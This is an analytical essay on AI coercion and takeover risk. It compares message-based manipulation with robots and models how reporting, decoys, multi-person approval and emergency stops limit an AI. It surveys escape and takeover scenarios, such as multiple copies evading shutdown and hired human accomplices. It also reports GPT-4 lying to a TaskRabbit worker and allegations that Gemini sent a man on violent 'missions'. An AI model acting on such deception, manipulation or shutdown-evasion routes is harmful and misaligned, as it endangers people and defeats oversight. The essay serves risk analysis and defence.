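The best-documented surrender happened in June 2025 in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, where Ukrainian troops had spent two weeks trying to retake a pair of fortified positions. The Washington Post's *Ukraine sends robots to war to break battlefield deadlock* reconstructs the operation from footage supplied by Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade and interviews with its commanders. A crew drove a small wheeled robot loaded with anti-tank mines into the Russians' dugout and blew it up. They parked a second one a few feet from the entrance, but before they could detonate it, a Russian held up a cardboard sign reading "WE WANT TO SURRENDER".

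A drone flying above two unarmed Russian men dipped to show that its pilot had understood them, then tilted to show them which way to walk. They followed it down a lane to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner.

People made all the decisions on the Ukrainian side. The robot had no camera, so its driver steered using video from the drone. The crew had orders to destroy the position rather than take prisoners, and they had made no demand. By Nozick's definition, this was not coercion, because they weren't planning the explosion to make resistance less attractive. The Russians surrendered because they had just seen the Ukrainians use force and expected them to use it again.

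Some official accounts make the operation sound more automated and less violent than this. In a statement of 9 July, quoted in *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops* (Fratsyvir, 2025), the brigade says drones and ground robots made the capture without infantry. But infantry were ready to advance, and soldiers took custody of the prisoners. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), a commander says nobody fired a shot in what appears to be the same operation, a claim that leaves out the explosions.

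Several surrenders to robots have also been announced as the first. In January 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer Devdroid published a video from the Pokrovsk area in which three Russians walk towards a robot armed with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, says this was probably a first, but that nobody had independently verified the video. The robot uses AI to help find targets, but a human operates it remotely. Devdroid's head of research, Oleg Fedorishin, suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, a Romanian news report. He also says that Russians have surrendered to the company's robots on other occasions.

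In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war. Press.lv's *Зеленский* (2026), a Russian-language report of his claim, adds that people currently control such robots from a safe distance.

The largest claim comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2026. Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians, partly by dropping armed robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that CNN could not verify this. In the army's own video, human soldiers guard the prisoners, some of whom describe eating bark and grass after their supplies ran out. Hungry, cut-off soldiers might have surrendered without the robots, so it is unclear how much the robots contributed.

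The June case is fairly strong evidence that a robot can bring about a surrender, even though the footage and the witnesses came from one side. None of the cases shows how often this works, because we would also need to know how often soldiers faced an armed robot and fought on. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, but that figure includes supply runs and evacuations.

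### Why a robot can afford to wait

People comply with a threat only if they believe that complying will spare them. This is hard for a blackmailer to establish, but easier on a battlefield, where a drone operator can see on video that a soldier has raised his hands and dropped his rifle. The pilot dipped the drone to tell the two Russians that he had read their sign. Ukraine had published a video in 2022 explaining how to surrender to a drone.

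Using a robot also makes it safer to accept a surrender. A prisoner may be hiding a grenade, so a nervous soldier has a reason to shoot him. Fedorishin points out that if a robot approaches instead, the worst outcome is losing the robot. The one in the June operation cost about $1,500. Its operators could therefore wait to see whether the Russians were sincere, which gave the Russians a better chance of surviving.

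The Ukrainians only needed these men to stop fighting and walk down a lane. If they had wanted the location of another unit, their robot would have had the same problem as the robot that needs the caretaker's door code.

A machine can also keep people away from a place. Kottasová and colleagues report a claim by the Third Army Corps that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a battery recharge every two days. But Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory. He compares using them alone to sending tanks without infantry.

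### The robot that killed a man in Dallas

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a robot to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. They had cornered him in a college building. When negotiations failed, they fixed explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the charge.

The police chose the plan and operated the robot, which made no decisions of its own. They had tried to talk the gunman into surrendering, but they used the robot to kill him, so this was force and not coercion. With the robot, they could kill him without sending an officer within range of his gun.

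The same distance can weaken the case for killing. An officer who shoots an armed man at close range can often claim self-defense, but an officer steering a robot from behind a wall usually can't. He has to argue that the man was a danger to others. He also has more time to try something else, because he is risking a robot instead of a colleague.

Perlo and colleagues note that robots already work as security guards in some public places. When a guard robot only films an intruder and calls for help, a person still has to stop the intruder. If the owner arms the robot, whoever gives it orders can use force without persuading a human guard to act.

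### When soldiers refuse

Rulers have always depended on human guards. In August 1991, Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin and his supporters gathered in the Russian parliament building, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at storming it. The coup collapsed within three days.

One person's refusal to use force is often not enough to prevent it. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown.

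In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. The defections may not have caused all of the difference, because soldiers are also more likely to abandon a ruler who already looks likely to lose. Still, rulers have good reason to worry about whether their troops will obey.

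Even dictators rely on others to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this dependence, because robots that replaced soldiers could all obey one person. Forethought, which published the paper, considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of the top AI projects most likely to attempt such a coup, even in established democracies, according to its summary, *AI-enabled coups*.

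Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that human enforcers "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. His main fear about such weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". These drones could coerce a population while rarely firing, since someone with an armed drone above their house may stay away from a protest.

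### How many people have to agree

A simple calculation shows why replacing some of the soldiers could matter almost as much as replacing all of them. Suppose a ruler needs at least 17 of his 20 army units to obey an illegal order, so his plan fails if four or more refuse. Each human commander has a 30% chance of refusing, and decides independently. Robot units always obey. If n units have human commanders, the chance that the plan succeeds is the chance that three or fewer of them refuse:

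P(success) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = 0 to 3

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i commanders refuse.

| Units with human commanders | Units of robots | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 15 | 97% |
| 3 | 17 | 100% |

The human commanders are equally principled in every row. The ruler's chances improve because there are fewer commanders, and so fewer people who could refuse.

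Real commanders watch each other, though, and nobody wants to be the only one to refuse or the only one to fire. If all the human commanders copied the first one to decide, the plan would succeed 70% of the time whether there were 20 of them or five. As their numbers fell, soldiers who can coordinate would therefore keep more of their power to stop a coup than soldiers who decide independently. They would lose it only when three or fewer units had human commanders.

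If 15 robots run the same software, one hidden instruction could turn all of them against the ruler. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty, meaning that an AI appears to serve its official commander but serves someone else, such as a person who helped build it.

### The people a robot army still needs

Today's robots do not remove many people from the chain of command. The robots in the June operation kept soldiers out of danger, but the operation still needed a three-person crew for the ground robot, support from a neighbouring unit, commanders, and infantry to receive the prisoners. Any of these people could have refused to take part.

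More autonomous robots would need fewer operators, but people would still have to program, supply, charge and repair them. Ukraine's dependence on outside suppliers became clear in October 2026, when Starshield, the American military version of the Starlink satellite service, stopped working properly on fast-moving equipment. This disrupted strike drones and the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian ones.

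The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* reports that two American officials and a Western official traced the order to the White House. A senior American official said the president had never made such a request. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that service was back to normal by 24 October.

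The following month, a Ukrainian official said that new limits had disrupted 10% of missions on the first day, half on the second and all on the third. Minval Politika's *СМИ* reports that SpaceX, which runs the service, denied that anything had changed.

So suppliers can stop some machines very quickly, but they may not care about the people those machines threaten. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is usually a fellow citizen, while Starshield's owner is a foreign government with its own aims. The October limit also affected only equipment moving faster than about 160 km/h, and no ground robot comes close to that speed. A supplier could cut the whole connection, but a robot that carried its own AI and could act without a link would keep working.

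A soldier who refuses to fire prevents that shot, but if a mechanic goes on strike, the robots keep working until they break down, and a crackdown may be over by then. Someone who refuses to change the batteries has more influence, since the robot that reportedly held off the Russians needed a recharge every two days. But a ruler may find it easier to persuade a few technicians than an army.

Technicians and remote operators also don't have to face a victim. In Milgram's obedience experiments, about 65% of participants gave what they thought was the strongest shock when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did so when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. The comparison isn't exact, because drone pilots may see their targets clearly on video, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect a person at a screen to refuse as often as a soldier in the street.

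Designers could also train the machines to refuse orders to attack civilians or keep a defeated president in office. That would restore some of the lost check, if the ruler couldn't have the robots retrained. But armies under pressure from rivals may not wait for such safeguards, and Forethought lists that pressure as a reason governments might adopt military AI too quickly.

### Opponents with machines of their own

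A ruler's opponents may have robots too, so an army can't assume its machines will go unopposed. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026), for example, describes an assault in which Russian drones defeated a Ukrainian force made up entirely of robots. Axe doesn't expect the defeat to matter much, because Ukraine is making tens of thousands of ground robots and a later assault could succeed.

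Operation Vivaldi shows how much help robots need against a well-armed enemy. According to The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*, Ukraine combined remotely controlled robots with elite infantry, aerial drones and electronic jamming. It regained 277 square kilometres of the 177,000 that Russia occupied. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, points out that fewer drones operated there than on some other parts of the front.

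But these are battles between armies, and a crowd outside a parliament has no jammers or interceptor drones. Amodei accepts that drones can counter drones, but only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He adds that a balance of power between rival countries would not protect their people, since each government could still use its machines against them.

To control a population, a ruler also needs to know who is resisting. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found in 2009 that governments with more mechanised armies were less likely to defeat insurgencies. They argued that soldiers who rely on vehicles have less contact with local people and learn less about who the insurgents are. Robots might have the same weakness. But Amodei expects AI to read and interpret a whole country's communications, which could give a ruler much of the information that foot patrols used to gather.

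### Robots that obey and robots that don't

A human ruler with obedient robots is a different danger from an AI that uses robots for its own ends, because the AI needs the robots to obey it instead of the ruler. Better methods for making robots obey their owner would reduce the risk from the AI, but they would also make a tyrant who owns robots more dangerous.

The surrenders in Ukraine don't fully demonstrate either danger, because human crews controlled the robots and answered to human commanders. They show that people will comply with an armed machine, but not that an AI could command one competently by itself or would want to.

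The two dangers could still occur together. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of the paper by Davidson and colleagues, argues that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to take power instead. He would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If he had replaced his soldiers with robots because the soldiers might disobey him, he would have nobody to send against the robots.

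## Which channel reaches more people, and which is easier to stop?

An AI that can only send messages could write to every caretaker in the country within the same minute, but a robot has to be near each person it affects. The table compares an AI with no robots to one that controls a single humanoid in the caretaker's neighbourhood.

| Feature | AI with software only | AI with one robot |
|---|---|---|
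| People reached | Anyone who reads or hears the message | Anyone in the same place |
| Cost per attempt | Cents of computing, plus the cost of getting attention | A share of the robot, its transport, charging and repairs |
| Distance | Makes almost no difference | Decides whether an attempt is possible |
| Speed | Thousands of attempts at once, though each may take days | One attempt at a time, possibly over in seconds |
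| Chance against one named person | Low if he has refused | High if he is within reach and the robot is capable enough, otherwise zero |
| Traceability | The account may be false or belong to someone else | Witnesses see a machine that has a maker and an owner |
| Reversibility | Victims seldom recover money or secrets | The robot can step out of a doorway, but nobody can undo a death |
| What the target can do | Refuse, verify, warn others | Get away, shut a door, cut the power, fight back |

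### Users and robots

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Humanoid makers shipped just over 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research, as cited in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That is one new robot for roughly every 30,000 OpenAI users.

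Other counts differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival firm's figure of 19,100. China alone shipped more than 40,000, according to a Chinese industry report described in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Even if makers kept up the highest of these rates all year, there would be about 15,000 users per robot.

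Few of these robots are near a door like the caretaker's. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, performance, research and producing training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. But most industrial robots are arms fixed in place, so they endanger only people who come within reach.

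The figure of 1.2 billion also overstates the reach of most AIs, because an AI writing from an unknown account still has to get people's attention.

### What an attempt costs

Recruiting people to talk to a political chatbot costs much more than running it. Chen and colleagues advertised theirs on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two messages to the chatbot. Each conversation cost about five cents in computing and between $2.39 and $3.68 once recruitment was included, depending on how the researchers found people. At those rates, 100,000 conversations would cost between $239,000 and $368,000, including about $5,000 for computing.

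Sending a robot costs more than running a conversation. The one parked outside the Russian dugout in June 2025 cost about $1,500, which is cheap by military standards but would pay for the computing behind 30,000 conversations. A robot that survives can go out again, but it has to travel. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, it needs almost two hours to cover 10 kilometres, if its battery lasts. At half an hour per person, including travel, a robot working day and night would take 5.7 years to reach 100,000 people.

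Some stages of a crime are still expensive, though, even when messages cost little to send. In romance-baiting scams, criminals win a victim's affection online before taking their money. Participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) said that senior specialists handle the last stage, when the victim pays large sums. The paper predicts that AI will take over much of the earlier work while people keep the last step. If so, the number of specialists would limit the number of victims, however many people the AI charmed.

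### One caretaker or 100,000

Suppose that one caretaker in 10,000 would agree to let a stranger into his building. This number and those that follow from it are illustrative. If the AI needs one particular building, and knows nothing else about its caretaker, its chance is 0.01%. If any building will do and it contacts 100,000 caretakers who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

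1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

On average, ten of them would agree. About 7,000 contacts would already give the AI an even chance of finding one.

A robot reaches fewer people than messages do but may be more likely to succeed against each one. Suppose it succeeds nine times in ten against anyone within reach. It still has no chance against a caretaker in another city. An AI that needs one particular door opened would do better with a robot if the robot can reach that door's caretaker, but messages would work better if any door will do.

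The result for software depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If all 100,000 caretakers use the same email filter and it blocks the message, every attempt fails, and sending more copies does not raise the chance of success.

The chance of persuading any one person also depends on how much the AI asks for. Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2024 test by Heiding and colleagues of a system that researched its targets online and wrote to them automatically. It got 54% of them to click, about the same as human experts, while ordinary phishing got 12%. Clicking a link is a much smaller request than opening a locked door, but when a click is all the AI needs, software can also be a serious threat to a particular person.

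### When somebody reports it

The more people an AI contacts, the likelier it is that one of them reports it. Suppose one caretaker in 1,000 does, and the first report ends the campaign. The AI contacts people one at a time, and each of them agrees, reports the attempt or does nothing. Those who do nothing leave the race where it was, so only the rates of agreement (p) and reporting (r) matter. The chance that an agreement comes first is

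p ÷ (p + r) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.0011 ≈ 9%

The campaign would end after about 900 contacts on average, so most of the 100,000 caretakers would never hear from the AI.

In practice, a report takes time to have an effect, and an AI may have more than one account. If it reaches m more people after a report and before anyone stops it, the chance that somebody agrees rises to 1 − (10/11) × 0.9999^m. If it has k accounts and each report closes only one, the chance is 1 − (10/11)^k.

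| Effect of reporting | Chance that at least one caretaker agrees |
|---|---|
| The first report ends the campaign at once | 9% |
| The campaign ends 1,000 contacts after the first report | 18% |
| The campaign ends 10,000 contacts after the first report | 67% |
| Each report closes one of ten accounts | 61% |

When an AI sends all 100,000 messages at once, later reports limit its reach only if someone can block unread messages. A fast response may therefore matter more than many reports.

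Scammers have a limited number of accounts to lose. They usually collect money through mule accounts, which often belong to unwitting people recruited with job offers or romance scams. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models fraud as a contest in which each side can run out of accounts. The defenders deploy AI decoys that pose as victims until the scammer gives them an account to send money to, which the defenders then report. The scammer tries to spot the decoys early, but if he is too suspicious, he also drops real victims.

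Decoys like these have worked on real scammers. In *Send to which account?* (2025), they obtained payment details in about 32% of conversations. Suppose one in every 100 people the AI contacts is a decoy, and each success ends the campaign as a report would. The chance that someone agrees before the campaign ends then falls from 9% to about 2%. But decoys are slow. Getting the details took about ten turns of conversation over a week, and the AI could contact many people in that time.

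In Satyam and colleagues' simulations, scamming stops being profitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the apparent victims. That should discourage a criminal, but it might not discourage an AI whose goal is to get a door opened, whether or not the campaign makes money.

It is also unclear how many people report fraud. American consumers reported $12 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, but the commission estimated that the true total could be as high as $195.9 billion. If it was that high, victims reported about 6% of their losses. These figures cover all fraud, with or without AI. People who recognize an attempted fraud may also report it more or less often than people who lose money.

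### Finding the culprit and undoing the damage

When police follow the money from a scam, they may find only the owner of a mule account, who never knowingly dealt with a scammer. A robot is easier to trace because neighbours see it arrive, cameras record it, and it can't be deleted afterwards. According to IT之家, five companies shipped 85% of humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, so investigators would have few makers to ask. If someone has hijacked the robot, though, its owner is also a victim, and investigators have to trace the hijacker online.

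Software can do lasting damage without touching anyone, because money lost to a scam is hard to recover and a published secret is even harder. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation into Zelle, a bank-owned American payment service. In 2023, its three largest owner banks reimbursed 12% of customers whom a scammer had tricked into sending money, compared with 38% of customers whose money someone else had sent without permission.

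Physical harm varies more in how reversible it is. If the robot only blocks the caretaker's way, he is free as soon as it moves, and the owner can replace a broken lock, but some injuries never heal.

### Defending against messages

An AI that can only use words needs someone's cooperation, so the caretaker can protect his own building by refusing. His refusal doesn't help the other 99,999 caretakers unless he warns them.

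Making everyone a little more careful does little to prevent a disaster that needs only one person to agree. If training halved the share of caretakers who agree, to one in 20,000, then about five would agree instead of ten, but the chance that at least one agrees would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%. To bring it below 10%, training would have to make agreement about 95 times rarer. Halving the number who agree would still be worthwhile if each agreement led only to the theft of one tenant's bicycle, because there would be half as many thefts.

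A better defence in that case is to require more than one person to approve the request. Suppose each building has two keyholders who decide independently and must both agree. The AI's chance of getting into a given building is then 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million, and its chance of getting into at least one of the 100,000 buildings is about 0.1%. This doesn't work if the second keyholder approves whatever the caretaker has approved, because the AI then has to fool only one person.

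Verification fails when the AI controls the means of checking. The caretaker can call the owner on a number he knows. But if he asks the AI on his phone to find the number and place the call, he may be talking to the same AI. Checking also doesn't help against a real threat.

Warnings fail when they arrive late or describe the attempt too narrowly. A notice about a caller who mentions a burst pipe won't help a caretaker who is told about a gas leak, and an AI can easily write a new story for each person. A warning about the request itself, such as "The owner will never phone to ask you to open the door," covers every story.

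### Defending against a robot

The caretaker can't stop a robot from using force by refusing to cooperate, but moving away from it can protect him. He can outrun one that moves at walking pace, and an unarmed one can't hurt him once he is out of its reach. This doesn't work if he is bedridden or locked in, or if the robot has a gun.

A strong door may delay a robot long enough for help to come. An electronic lock is a poor barrier if the AI controlling the robot also controls the lock. Stairs stop many wheeled robots, but some legged robots can climb them.

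A mobile robot carries a battery, so it will keep moving after someone turns off the building's electricity. To cut its power, the caretaker may have to get within reach of its arms to press an emergency button, and a heavy humanoid that loses power may fall on him. Disconnecting it from the network is safer, but that won't stop a robot that runs its AI on board.

Whether people can physically stop a robot depends on who is there. Several adults might pin down a robot that one frail person couldn't push away. Neighbours across the street can also see a man struggling with a robot, but they couldn't tell if he were reading a threat on his phone.

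### Many copies and shared controllers

Both sets of defences get weaker when the AI runs in more than one place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that switching off a computer is often an effective safeguard. It works when people notice the danger in time, know which machines are involved and can do without them. If several copies of a system are running, stopping one ends the activity only if the others depend on it or someone can stop them too. By the earlier arithmetic, ten copies with separate accounts have a 61% chance of getting at least one agreement, even if the first report against each copy stops that copy immediately.

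Stopping every copy may still be too late. If one of them has already hired a locksmith, he will keep driving to the building after the last copy is stopped. The people in charge may also hesitate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can retain the legal and technical power to shut a system down but have no workable way to run its services without it. An owner whose AI controls the heating, lifts and payroll for 200 buildings may wait for certainty before turning it off.

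Copies of the same AI share weaknesses. A filter that recognises one copy's writing may recognise the others', and a company that runs them all on its own computers can stop them together. It can't stop copies that someone else has downloaded.

Robots are limited mainly by their reach, but that limit disappears if one system controls many of them. IT之家 reports that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 humanoids in one company's theme parks by the end of 2026. The report doesn't indicate that they will share a controller. If they did, an AI that took over that controller could act against visitors near all of them at once, and a visitor who ran from one robot might come within reach of another.

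A shared controller also lets the operator stop all 1,000 robots from one place. Suppose a stop command works 95% of the time. If each robot has its own controller and the failures are independent, about 50 robots will keep moving, and staff can deal with them one by one. With a shared controller, there is a 95% chance that every robot stops and a 5% chance that none does. An average of 50 robots keep moving in both cases, but only the shared controller is likely to ever leave staff facing all 1,000. If the AI has taken over that controller, it could also block the stop command, so the robots need an emergency stop that bypasses the controller.

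## Does an AI need robots to overpower people?

An AI that took over a thousand robots would endanger the people near them. Most AI systems have no robots to take over, so many people conclude that these systems could cheat or blackmail individuals but could never defeat humanity as a whole.

### Why a body might be necessary

An AI needs a person or a machine to carry out any physical task, such as turning a key, loading a rifle or carrying a parcel. If it has no machine to use, it can only ask a person, who can refuse.

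People also control the AI's power supply. The AI runs on servers in data centres, which have backup power, but anyone who gets into the building can cut the electricity. If a dictator's guards left, he could still block the doorway himself, whereas an AI without a body would have to persuade the guards to stay.

People may not need to shut an AI down, because a data centre stops working without technicians to replace failed parts, electricians to maintain the power supply, and drivers to bring fuel for the generators. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has pointed out that few if any robots are agile enough to repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables.

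An AI that killed or drove away the people who maintain its data centre would soon stop running. Suppose that the data centre depends on ten systems, such as its cooling pumps and its grid connection, and that each has a 5% chance per month of developing a fault that only a person can repair. The chance that all ten are still working after m months without people is 0.95^(10m), which is 60% after one month, 5% after six months and 0.2% after a year. These numbers are made up, and spare pumps and duplicate cables would improve the odds, but the spares would wear out too.

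### How people worried about AI answer

Amodei calls AI's lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to his warning that highly capable AI could take over the world. He answers that even if bodies matter, an AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build its own fleet of robots. He also doubts that effective control requires physical presence, since people already do a lot for others they have never met.

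In any large company, a clerk will pay an invoice on the orders of a director she has never met, but she does so because the company pays her, the order came through the usual system, and a colleague could confirm it. These reasons apply when an AI already sends out the company's orders, but not when an AI writes from an unknown account. Amodei's point is therefore much more convincing where people have given an AI a place in their organisation.

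The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* treats the focus on robots as a misconception. The institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, argues that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection to beat the financial markets, manipulate leaders and invent weapons. Even if nobody could build robots, a rich enough AI could "easily pay or manipulate many humans to unwittingly do its bidding". The institute adds that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

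But people control tigers with cages and guns, which somebody had to make by hand. A person with only a telephone could still get a tiger into a cage, but only if a zookeeper followed their instructions. The comparison therefore holds only if people would cooperate with an AI, which sceptics doubt.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, offers a more detailed argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He doesn't assume superhuman intelligence, only an AI that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training it might take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy might take 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for

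10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

in total, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that many skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could make money by trading, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and recruit allies on Earth by promises, deception or blackmail.

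The AIs' human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AIs what Karnofsky calls a headquarters. Because people would officially own it, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown.

Karnofsky's numbers suggest that the AIs would have enough thinkers, but even 300 million copies couldn't do physical work without bodies. He also assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, because he is asking only whether they could win.

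Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that people would lose a fight with an AI, as they argue in "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter addresses how an AI could threaten us when it's "stuck inside a computer". In a fictional story in the book, an AI called Sable uses human helpers before it has robots. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. An AI that used resources on that scale after people had died would need machines to dig, build and repair, even if it hadn't needed them at first.

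Sienicki and Sienicki make a more cautious reply. They call a body one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators, and they summarise what gives an AI power as

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

In the formula, c is what the AI can work out, a is how far it acts on its own, r is the resources it can use, d is the authority people have delegated to it, k is how well it coordinates with others, and η is its surroundings, including safeguards. The paper does not specify the function F, so nobody can use it to calculate anything. F has no separate term for a body, so a robot would count as a resource under r, as would a person with a van.

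Experiments have shown that language models can choose and use software tools, but as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, those results don't establish that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure.

Apart from taking over machines that already exist, every one of these replies relies on people doing physical work for the AI.

### Hiring people for errands

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported an early test in which the model got a person to help it. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. With a researcher's help, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

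The test showed that a model could lie to get help, but the help was a few seconds of work on a screen that the worker had no reason to object to. The model also needed a researcher's assistance, which it would not have had acting alone.

By 2026 an AI could hire people for physical jobs through a service designed for that purpose. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a marketplace that two software developers launched on 1 February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, AI agents hire them to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events, and the workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent can search the profiles by skill or location and message the person it chooses, or post a task with a budget and wait for people to apply.

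In its first weeks, RentAHuman seems to have had plenty of willing workers but few serious jobs from AI agents. More than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February, according to a WIRED report cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. A reporter who offered his services for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Some of the requests were nonsense, and people rather than AI agents had written some of them, according to heise online.

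Later in the year, the company claimed in its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator that it now collects data for AI and robotics companies and takes part in experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat. The company has an obvious interest in making this sound impressive, and it doesn't say how much the AI does without help.

The security concern would remain even if this particular company failed. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that security specialists usually assume an attacker who needs accomplices must find them slowly, through criminal forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. That difficulty limits how many attacks can include a physical step. A marketplace where software can search for people and pay them removes much of that difficulty.

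In the caretaker's case, the AI could now send a locksmith to the building by telling him that a tenant has lost her keys. The locksmith would be doing his usual work for his usual fee. The caretaker's refusal would matter only if he was there to tell the locksmith that the story was false, or if the locksmith asked for proof that the customer lived there.

### The Gavalas complaint

A locksmith who believes a false story thinks he is doing an ordinary job. A lawsuit against Google alleges that a chatbot sent a man to do something violent.

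Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026. According to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans. His family's lawyers say that within days the conversations began to resemble a romance. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the allegation that he came to believe Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

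The complaint says that Gemini then gave Gavalas "missions". The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes one in which it allegedly told him that a humanoid robot was arriving by cargo flight, and that he should intercept the truck carrying it and stage an accident that would destroy the vehicle and any witnesses. He drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near the airport, carrying knives and tactical gear. The headline on O'Brien's report says Gavalas resisted the call for violence, but according to The Indian Express, the complaint says the only reason the attack did not happen was that "no truck appeared".

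Gavalas also had doubts, but he checked the story with the chatbot that had produced it. He allegedly asked whether he was in a very realistic role-playing game, and the chatbot dismissed the question. When he sent it a photograph of a licence plate, it allegedly told him that the car belonged to people who were following him.

Google told CBS News that it had designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. The company said Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but added that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". The allegations come from one side, which chose its excerpts from about two months of conversations.

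If the accounts of the Gavalas case are accurate, a chatbot with no body or money got a man to travel armed to a real place, expecting to hurt people. That is far more serious than anything in the RentAHuman reports. The case is weaker evidence about people who have refused, because nothing in the reports suggests that Gavalas refused and then changed his mind. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes his father calling him a "vulnerable user", and the family's lawyer told O'Brien that Gavalas had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce.

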